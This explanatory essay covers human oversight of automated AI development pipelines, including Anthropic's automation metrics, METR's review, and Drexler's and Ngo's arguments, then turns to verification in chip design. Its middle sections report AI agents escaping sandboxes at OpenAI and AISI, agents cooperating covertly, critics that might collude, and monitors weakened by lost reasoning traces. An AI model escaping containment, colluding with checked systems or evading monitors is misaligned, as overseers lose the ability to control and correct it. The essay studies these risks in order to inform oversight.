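# Human oversight and verification of AI systems produced by automated development pipelines

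## Automated AI development and what has to be checked

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make each new model through a series of steps, from a research idea to a product in use. A few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now write much of the code, run many of the experiments and grade many of the results, often as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each action. An automated development pipeline is a series of these steps in which software and AI agents do most of the work.

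Human oversight of a pipeline means that people can find out what it is producing and can correct or stop it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two reasons to expect oversight to weaken as automation grows. AI-run research leaves less material that people can follow. It also moves faster, so researchers, executives and governments have less time to notice a problem and act on it. Some workshop participants expected automation to progress rapidly to very capable systems, while others expected an early plateau. By October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw oversight falling behind. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that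 risks now appear during development itself.

### From idea to released model

Development starts when a researcher picks a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would improve the translation of legal texts, and designs an experiment to answer it. In some projects AI systems now propose and test their own ideas, according to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026, but people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes one such project. Agents running on Claude, the company's model, worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents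 closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the figures show improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgment than a researcher.

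The next step is to write the code for an experiment that tests the idea. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Engineers there state the goal, and Claude usually works out the method. Automation has gone furthest where people can set the measure of success in advance. For each release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

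Preparing data means collecting text, discarding what is poor or unsafe, and building exercises for the model to practise on. Toner and colleagues describe how developers now use language models to filter training data and grade solutions on a very large scale, which once required human judgment. One employee of a leading company told the workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. The employee could not have built nearly so many alone. People still choose what the exercises should teach, but one person can hardly examine a thousand environments closely, and a scoring error in one of them may affect the next model without anyone noticing.

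Training itself has always been automatic. A program shows the model batches of examples and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. People decide which runs get the available computing power and fix what breaks. AI has begun to take over the repairs. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such work usually takes two to three days.

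In evaluation, software runs the trained model on tests, and another model often grades the answers. People design the tests, set the pass marks and interpret unexpected results. They also decide whether to release the model, but developers often use a new model in their own research before its public release. Through this internal deployment, a flawed model that nobody outside the company has seen can affect the code and data of its successor.

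After release, developers monitor the model in use because its performance can change when real-world data diverge from its training data, which a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center calls model drift. Developers also monitor the agents inside their own companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes this kind of oversight. An automated system checks actions before agents carry them out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. People examine the cases that other automated monitors rank as most serious.

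### Boundedness, reliability and intended behavior

Suppose a company runs a pipeline that produces a new document-translation model every day. Overnight, agents gather the errors users reported, collect new examples, train a candidate and test it. In the morning, someone has to decide whether the candidate should replace yesterday's model.

The first property to check is boundedness, which means that the system's abilities, resources and effects stay within stated limits. For a translation model, the limits might be that it reads only the document a user submits, has no network connection, uses a fixed amount of memory and cannot write working attack software. An engineer can confirm the network limit by inspecting the setting. Limits on abilities are harder to confirm, because training on many technical manuals may give the model knowledge that nobody asked for.

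Reliability is how rarely a system fails at its task under the conditions in which people use it. Say the company will accept one seriously wrong translation in a thousand. If testers draw *n* documents at random from real use and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. To meet the company's limit, they need about 3,000 documents without a serious error. The result holds only for the kinds of documents they sampled. A model that does well on typed contracts may do badly on scanned handwriting.

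Intended behavior is what the developers meant the system to do, including in cases they did not test. For example, a contract might contain a sentence telling the translator to leave out clause nine. The developers meant the model to translate that sentence like any other. A model that obeyed it could still have an excellent reliability score, because such sentences rarely appear in test documents, and could stay within every limit on memory and network access.

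Two kinds of checking apply to all of these properties. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation is checking that the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification for an English-to-German translation model requires it to copy every number exactly. A short script can check this by comparing the numbers in both texts. But German uses the comma as a decimal point, so a German reader would take a contract price of "1,500" to mean one and a half. The model passes verification even though the price is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A German accountant would notice the error within a page or two, but the script would keep approving such contracts.

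In ordinary software, a reviewer could find the line of code that copies numbers and see what it does, but a trained network has no such line. Its developers write a training program, which a person can read, and that program produces the network's parameters. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction to language models, likens training to a big loop that changes the parameters slightly on each pass. If the model has learned anything as definite as a rule about numbers, that rule is spread across a great many parameters. A fairly small model has 7 billion of them. Reading one every second, day and night, would take about 220 years and reveal very little, because a single parameter seldom has a meaning of its own. Reviewers can read the pipeline's code, but they have to judge the model largely by running it and observing the results, and their tests cover only the inputs that a person or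 program supplied.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Toner and colleagues found that public evidence on the extent of automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic grades tasks on a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. IT之家 reported that more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading more broadly, as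 making consequential decisions such as which direction research should take. A task can count as AL4 even if AI made no such decisions, since a person may still have chosen the task and written the prompt.

To get the 26% figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Claude models therefore rated work done by Claude, and an error common to both raters would not show up in the result. The growth since February is probably real, because a modest bias in the ratings could not turn 1% into 26%, but the exact share is much less certain.

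METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside assessment in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), training compute, headcount and AI use. The visit led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

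The main published evidence for acceleration is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a constant pace with one jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. All the estimates are above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the published data don't establish how large it is.

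METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training fully on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

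Readers cannot check much of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

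Oversight is difficult at this pace because a company that doubles its computing power can run about twice as many agents and experiments, but its staff cannot read twice as many pages in a day. In the translation pipeline, reading 3,000 test documents at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, a day's work for more than sixty people, to check one property of one model that will be replaced the next day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. According to IT之家, automated systems monitoring the company's own agents already flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of those reach a person. If people insist on reading everything, their reading speed limits the pace of development. For example, if review takes a tenth of the original development time, speeding up the other nine tenths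 cannot make development more than ten times faster. If people read only a sample, software and other models do the rest of the checking, and people then need a way to find out how well those checks work.

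## Drexler's argument that oversight need not slow development

Human review slows development only where the work has to wait for it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought that the fastest part of AI development would hardly need to wait. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which general ability comes from many systems that each perform a bounded task rather than from one agent with its own goals. One of these services is developing new services, so AI can speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Sections 23 and 24 discuss what people would still do in such a world.

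### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Section 23 is mainly about applications, the AI systems that people use for particular tasks. Drexler holds that human guidance is usually essential to their value and safety, and that making guidance easy is part of developing them. People would guide ordinary development at every stage, from choosing the task through design, training and testing to user feedback and upgrades. He rejects the picture of a person who meets a finished, all-purpose AI and has to explain to it what people want.

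Developers would describe the task in plain language and limit its purpose, resources and side effects. The system would learn partly by observing people do the task, and developers would pool corrections from many users so that each user had less to correct. Models that predict human approval would supply common-sense defaults. When these models predicted that people would care about a choice but could not predict whether they would approve, the system would ask someone. A translation service built this way might translate most of a contract unaided and ask a lawyer only about one ambiguous liability clause. Other AI systems would criticize the system's plans and watch its actions.

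Section 24 addresses the concern that competition will drive people out of AI research. If every human step takes time, the developer that removes the most people moves fastest, but perhaps less safely. Drexler answers that "AI R&D" covers very different kinds of work. Basic technology research improves algorithms, network architectures, training methods and research tools. These improvements feed into the next round of research, forming a loop that can run faster as AI does more of the work. Application development happens outside this loop and uses its results to build systems that act in the world, such as the driving software for a car. The question of whether human involvement would slow the improvement of AI is therefore about basic research, while concerns about danger are mostly about applications.

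Human involvement takes different forms. *Participation* means acting inside the research loop, for example by approving each experiment before it runs, and can cause delay. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by trying a new component in an application and reporting how well it worked. *Monitoring* means observing how information flows, how resources are allocated and what finished components can do, so that people can intervene if something looks unsafe.

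People guide the loop through a feedback signal, which might help train the research systems or decide which projects get computing power. The loop can keep running while people prepare the next signal. In the translation pipeline, agents could try hundreds of training methods overnight while two linguists spent the week judging last week's output. Monitors also watch from outside the loop and step in only when they see a reason to. Drexler concludes that human participation in the loop would become optional, and that developers could run basic research at full speed while keeping the human roles that safety may depend on. In section 26 he calls the oversight that basic research needs "minimal".

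Drexler's conclusion covers only basic research, a narrower scope than the section's title, "Human oversight need not impede fast, recursive AI technology improvement", might suggest. He leaves out the many applications that he expects to need extensive human involvement. He also warns that faster progress creates more room for bad choices, and that better tools for guidance do not guarantee a good outcome. When he revisited the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he repeated the argument and added that the kind of strongly recursive research he had discussed had not yet occurred.

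Drexler's conclusion holds only if research loops have no direct effect on the world, monitors can understand what they watch, someone acts on a warning in time, and AI critics do not collude with the systems they check. He defends the last condition in a separate section but says very little about what monitors should look for. In Section 24, he places the possible kinds of misbehavior, and the monitoring and interventions they would require, outside the section's scope and leaves them to later experience and safety research.

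### Research systems with access to the world

Drexler wrote that research loops "need not" have direct effects on the world, meaning that a developer could arrange for them to have none. This seemed natural in 2019, when a program that searched for better network designs did little else and the translation system it helped to build was a separate product. By 2026, one general model was often both the research tool and the product. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to the public and also uses it for much of its own research, so an improvement or a defect in the model affects both. AISI notes that today's AI systems can also browse the internet and use other tools.

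OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, models it was testing internally, one of them an unreleased research prototype, escaped their test environment and gained access to outside services, including systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, so in Drexler's terms it belonged to research, yet it directly affected other companies.

Drexler could reply that developers should keep research systems apart from the outside world, and that his argument still holds for those who do. OpenAI has moved in that direction, with plans in its technical report on the incident to add network and access protections across all its research, run code in confinement and increase monitoring. But separation takes away some of the speed that Drexler hoped to preserve. OpenAI put strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while engineers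 fixed the weaknesses.

Isolation can also make a test less informative. AISI gave agents internet access in a test of their hacking ability because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used that access against real targets. A fully isolated test would have prevented this but revealed less about what the agents could do. Even if a company isolates its research well, a model leaves the research environment when it is released, so somebody still has to check the model itself.

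### What monitors can understand

A company can record network traffic and computing time fairly easily. It is much harder to find out what a new component can do, because developers can learn so little from its parameters. They therefore watch what agents do and write. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical method, in which one frontier agent (an agent built on one of the most capable models) reviews another's actions and reasoning text.

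A model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what it writes while working toward an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that the method may be fragile, and they urge developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. That advice complicates Drexler's picture of a monitor standing outside the loop, because work inside the loop changes the evidence the monitor gets. For example, if research agents find that the translation model runs faster and just as accurately without written reasoning, and adopt the change overnight, the monitors will then have only finished translations to examine.

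*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make a model monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. This trend does not establish how much misbehavior monitors now miss in daily use, but it is evidence against assuming that a monitor's understanding will keep up by itself. Discussing the tighter security that followed the summer's incidents, Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers can contain only what they can see.

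Drexler could also reply that developers can build narrower components. If a component only filters training data or only scores translations, a reviewer knows its task and can test how well it performs it. Drexler thought efficiency would favor such components, since anything a component does besides its task wastes resources, and developers who optimize for the task will select against that waste.

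Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, expected the opposite. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that a developer who insists on modules with roles people can understand will lose to one who lets training determine the structure. Even on the fairly simple tasks of the time, systems trained as a whole were outperforming systems assembled from hand-designed parts. Many tasks are also hard to divide, such as writing Ngo's own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. And if many services need the same underlying abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once, in one system. Ngo concluded that it is hard to make powerful services safe one by one, and that weak services are hard to combine into a competitive system.

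Later developments have supported Ngo on this point. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialized systems, whereas a single language model could translate, summarize and write code. He still considered it specialization when developers adapt such a model to a task with further training and instructions. But a general model instructed to translate keeps its other abilities, so a reviewer cannot infer its limits from its assigned task. Developers can still build narrow components, which may be good enough for some steps of a pipeline. Using them where a general model does better loses some performance, and Ngo does not estimate how much.

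### AI critics and collusion

Other AI systems might be able to follow work that people cannot, so Drexler proposes that developers use AI of comparable ability for supervision. During development, these AI critics would look for goals and mechanisms that could lead to harmful plans. Once a system was in use, they would check its plans and actions, and warn people or intervene.

Critics would be worthless if they colluded with the systems they check to deceive people. Drexler thinks such collusion would require "peculiar and fragile preconditions", which developers can disrupt. In a later summary, he says developers can use systems that differ in ability, knowledge and role, have the critics compete to find flaws, and give them no memory of earlier rounds. Without memory, two systems cannot build up a bargain to approve each other's work.

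Developers have to create and maintain these conditions. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the July incident. This is weak evidence against Drexler's view of collusion, because agents cooperating as they work is different from a critic covering for an agent. It is better evidence that developers cannot assume their agents work separately.

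Critics can also fail without colluding, by making the same mistakes. Suppose each of two critics misses one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action one time in a hundred. If the second critic misses half of the actions that the first one missed, both miss one in twenty. Two copies of the same model will tend to miss the same actions, in which case the second copy adds almost nothing. Drexler's advice to use diverse critics would help here too, but it is hard to apply. A model from another company would probably make different mistakes, but using it might expose unreleased work to a competitor. An older model from the same company avoids that problem but may not understand what the newer one is doing.

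A critic also works only if someone has switched it on. OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. OpenAI had left those guardrails off for the test to measure the models' full hacking ability.

### Acting on a warning

Drexler is right that development can continue while people monitor it from outside, but this avoids delay only as long as nobody has to intervene. If development never waits for review, unchecked models accumulate. Suppose a pipeline produces a new model every *c* days, each built partly with the help of the one before, and a thorough review takes *r* days. By the time a reviewer finds a fault, the pipeline has produced about *r*/*c* more models that may have inherited it. With a ten-day review, that is ten models if the pipeline produces one a day and 240 if it produces one an hour. Hiring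 more reviewers lets a company review more models, but it does not shorten a review whose steps have to be done in order. A company that will tolerate at most five unreviewed successors therefore has to review faster or slow the pipeline down.

Some harm also happens too quickly for later review to prevent. Taylor and colleagues describe a core approach in which monitors block an agent's action before it can do damage. An action that a monitor can block has to wait for the monitor's decision, so the monitor is inside the loop. The wait is short when the monitor is a program, as it is at Anthropic, but may last hours if a person has to decide. Drexler's claim about speed therefore holds best for automated monitoring, the quality of which depends on the critics.

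OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again got out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, because the upgrades it made after July were insufficient, Kahn reported in September (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) halted its highest-risk hacking tests after its own incident (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most testing around the start of October, once it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. In both cases people stopped the work after agents had already acted outside their limits, whereas Drexler wanted monitors to prevent such behavior.

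Competition may also make people less willing to stop. Ngo expected strong pressure to remove people for efficiency. Investors would have no reason to pay a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. The company might then become a single automated system pursuing a goal as open-ended as shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and took it more seriously than other threats.

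Drexler expected people to keep the high-level decisions, since these are rarely urgent and leaders have good reason to weigh the options themselves. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (2017), which draws on an earlier version of the report, is "fairly sceptical" of this. The disagreement matters because sections 23 and 24 show at most that a careful developer need not fall far behind. A hurried developer can still save money by cutting the monitors, even when they cause no delay. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described how the pace of development and the rising price of computing were already putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models.

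An assessment of any actual pipeline must therefore establish who reads the results, how quickly, and what power they have to stop the work. Suppose a critic flags the new translation model at 3 a.m. and the person on duty reads the flag at 9 a.m. By then, customers may be using the model, and agents may be using its output to train the next one. The person on duty may understand the model, or only a summary written by another model. They may be free to withdraw the model at once, or may first have to persuade the manager who promised it to a client that day.

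## Chip design: verifying circuits generated by software

For decades, chip companies have accepted designs that nobody can read in full. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, the tiny switches that make up its logic, and software called electronic design automation chooses the position of nearly every one. Engineers write a fairly short description of what the circuit should do, programs turn it into a drawing that a factory can manufacture, and other programs check the result of each automatic step.

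### From specification to manufacture

Suppose a company wants a chip for an electronic door lock. Under the specification, the door opens for anyone with a valid badge and either the right PIN or a matching fingerprint. An engineer turns the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the circuit's registers (small memory cells) and the logic that updates them at each tick of the clock. The rule for the lock takes one line: *open = (badge AND PIN) OR (badge AND fingerprint)*. RTL is usually the last version of a design that people read.

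Engineers check the RTL by simulating it. A test program feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with those of a reference model, a simpler program based on the same specification but written separately. Engineers use coverage targets to decide when they have simulated enough. They might require the tests to run every line of RTL and reach every situation on a list, such as a correct PIN together with a correct fingerprint.

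Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercise, but a test can exercise part of a design without checking the result. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined projects from Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on a shared chip. The median project's tests covered about 67% of the design and contained one assertion, a condition the circuit must satisfy. AI-written code with valid syntax passed these projects' tests 95–97% of the time, which probably reflects weak tests more than good code.

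Professional tests have gaps too. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) inserted 564 bugs into four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and ran the project's own tests. Of these, 68 changed the circuit's behavior during the tests without making any test fail. One of the four parts produces electrical pulses, and its test program discards any pulse with an unexpected period, including pulses that would reveal a bug that changes the period.

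Property checking is more thorough. The engineer states a rule, such as "the lock never opens without a valid badge", and a program considers every state the circuit can reach. It returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. A careless rule can hold simply because it covers a situation that can never occur, such as a badge being both valid and invalid. Engineers therefore also check that the situation in the rule can occur.

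A synthesis program then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It rearranges the logic to make the circuit smaller or faster, so the netlist may not resemble the RTL. Logical equivalence checking proves that both versions compute the same thing.

Placement and routing software gives each gate a position and draws the wires. Timing analysis adds up the delays along the paths between registers to check that signals arrive before the next clock tick. At one gigahertz, each signal has about one nanosecond. Since the layout software may have added or changed gates to meet this limit, engineers repeat the equivalence check. Layout rule checks confirm that every wire is wide enough and far enough from its neighbors for the factory to make it. Another program works out the circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the netlist.

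At final sign-off, the engineers responsible for each area record that their checks passed, or explain why a remaining violation is acceptable, and a manager sends the layout to the factory. They all take responsibility for the checks without having read the layout. A mistake is expensive because a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit, costs an estimated $30 million or more for one of the newest processes (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026).

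### A worked equivalence check

The engineer's rule for the door lock uses three gates. With *b* for badge, *p* for PIN and *f* for fingerprint, it is

A = (b AND p) OR (b AND f).

The synthesis program finds a version with two gates:

B = b AND (p OR f).

To compare them, the checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins their outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. It then asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, for any *b*, *p* and *f* that make the final output 1. There are two ways this could happen:

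- **A = 1 and B = 0.** For A to be 1, *b* must be 1 and at least one of *p* and *f* must be 1. But then B is also 1, which is a contradiction.
- **A = 0 and B = 1.** For B to be 1, *b* must be 1 and at least one of *p* and *f* must be 1. If *p* is 1, then (b AND p) is 1 and so is A. If *f* is 1, then (b AND f) is 1 and so is A. Both cases contradict A = 0.

No input makes the outputs differ, so the circuits are equivalent. Suppose a bug in the synthesis program had instead produced *b AND (p XOR f)*, where XOR means exclusive-or. The solver would return *b* = *p* = *f* = 1, and the engineer could see that the door stays shut for someone who passes every check. The two circuits agree on the other seven inputs, so a single random test would miss the bug seven times out of eight.

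A simulator can test a circuit with three inputs by trying all eight combinations. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 128 input bits and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. Simulation can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the adder's possible inputs.

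The solver avoids testing each input separately by using the structure of the circuits. Given two 64-bit adders, it can prove that they carry the same value out of the lowest bit, use that fact to prove the same for the next bit, and continue to the top. These 64 small proofs cover every input. For circuits with memory, the checker pairs the registers of the two versions and proves that both registers in each pair always receive the same value. Some circuits, especially large multipliers, are much harder to check, and a solver may run out of time.

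The proof shows only that the two versions agree. If the engineer had typed OR instead of the first AND, the netlist would contain the same mistake and pass the check. The checker could also have a bug, so many companies buy it from a different supplier than the one that makes their synthesis program.

### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. The computer used a Pentium, a processor Intel had introduced the year before. Intel's testers had already found the flaw in May, and the company had quietly corrected the design for later chips because it considered the problem trivial.

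The Pentium divides by a kind of long division and looks up each digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0, an error too large for the later steps to correct. Intel blamed a script that had left the five entries out. But when the engineer Ken Shirriff read the table from the chip's transistors under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), he found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, along a boundary that Intel had calculated wrongly. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, blamed a faulty proof that testers had trusted, but Shirriff thinks this does not fit the chip's history.

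Only about one in 9 billion random divisions gives a wrong result. A billion random tests would have had about a 10% chance of finding an error, and reaching a 95% chance would have taken about 27 billion tests. A coverage target for the table might also have missed the error, because the designers had treated the missing entries as ones that no division would reach and could have left them off the list of entries to test.

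Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM then stopped shipping computers with the chip, and on December 19 Intel agreed to replace every faulty Pentium, which cost it $475 million. Intel could not send a software fix because the Pentium had no way to load one.

An equivalence check would have passed the faulty table if the RTL already contained it. Intel needed a proof that each digit from the table leaves a remainder that the next steps can handle. Its competitor AMD soon worked with outside researchers to prove that the division method in its new processor was correct, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. By the late 2000s, Intel relied mainly on formal proof to check the arithmetic units of its Core i7.

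### Industry surveys

Even with these methods, few chips are right the first time. Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells design software, regularly survey engineers about their projects. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of engineers working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Earlier editions gave 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*.

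The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey recruited participants differently from 2024 on, so part of the fall from 24% to 14% may come from asking different people. The 2026 edition used the same approach as the 2024 one and had 320 participants from custom-chip projects. Its figure of 5% represents 16 people and has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the latest fall. But many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially hard to get right.

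A second version is also sometimes planned. Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Citing the 2024 survey, he attributes 70% of the extra versions to design errors that followed changes in the specification. Equivalence checking cannot catch an error that comes from an engineer misreading such a change, because it compares the design only with what the engineer wrote.

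Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. The share was 53% in 2018, and Siemens' *Part 8* of that year's results describes it as nearly constant since 2012. However, Siemens' *Part 8* of the 2022 results reports that demand for verification engineers had risen by 6.2% a year since 2007, compared with 2.7% for design engineers. By then, the average project had about one verification engineer for each design engineer, and some processor projects had five for each. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification, so verification took up about three quarters of all engineering time on an average project. The ratio still reached five to one in demanding areas in the 2024 edition, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*.

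Harry Foster, who leads the studies at Siemens, sees no single cause for the decline. Chips now contain many processors and depend heavily on software. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though every block is correct, the tests meet their coverage targets and the formal properties hold. They fail because parts verified by separate teams interact in ways that nobody specified.

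### AI agents as designers and checkers

AI is now common in chip verification, although few companies use it at every stage. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey reported using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% used it broadly across the whole process. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, as well as language models. Participants named trust, explainability, data quality, and connecting AI to existing tools among the main obstacles.

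Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, describe an agent system from their company, Verkor, that turned a 219-word requirements document into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The agent wrote the RTL and the test programs, but the expected results came from Spike, an existing simulator for that type of processor. In one comparison with Spike, the new processor wrote a wrong value to a register. The agent traced the signals and found that, after a jump, the processor was still executing an instruction it should have discarded.

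Because other people had written Spike, it could expose this mistake. The requirements document was a weaker safeguard. The agent sometimes produced a much slower processor when Verkor left out the line that limited clock cycles per instruction. The layout used an academic process that no factory offers, so the design has not been manufactured.

For its second system, Verkor used models released in April 2026 and asked its agents to design an accelerator that runs language models. The agents took about 80 hours to produce a design with 5,129 arithmetic units, which Verkor mapped to a reprogrammable chip. They had a reference program in Python, but the chip used less precise arithmetic, so its answers differed slightly even when the circuit was right. The agents had to trace each difference to its cause. Most were harmless rounding, but one came from a faulty unit for computing exponentials.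 In a separate project, the system tested a 32-bit adder on 918,000 inputs, about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become "the major bottleneck".

Letting a fixed program decide what to accept can reduce the need for review. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the research center imec in which AI agents propose changes to a design, but an ordinary program runs the official tests and accepts a change only if the results improve. An agent cannot declare its own work finished. The system solved 89 of 92 tasks in one benchmark, and the researchers could later replay all 866 acceptance decisions from stored records.

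Wang and colleagues then examined 448 designs that had passed the official tests and found that 31 were wrong. The real number may be higher because they had reference designs for only 216. When they turned the errors into new tests, these caught 22 of the 31. While improving another circuit, they used a formal check to find a communication bug that two sets of simulation tests had missed. The acceptance program had applied its rule correctly every time, but the rule could reject only designs with errors that the tests detected.

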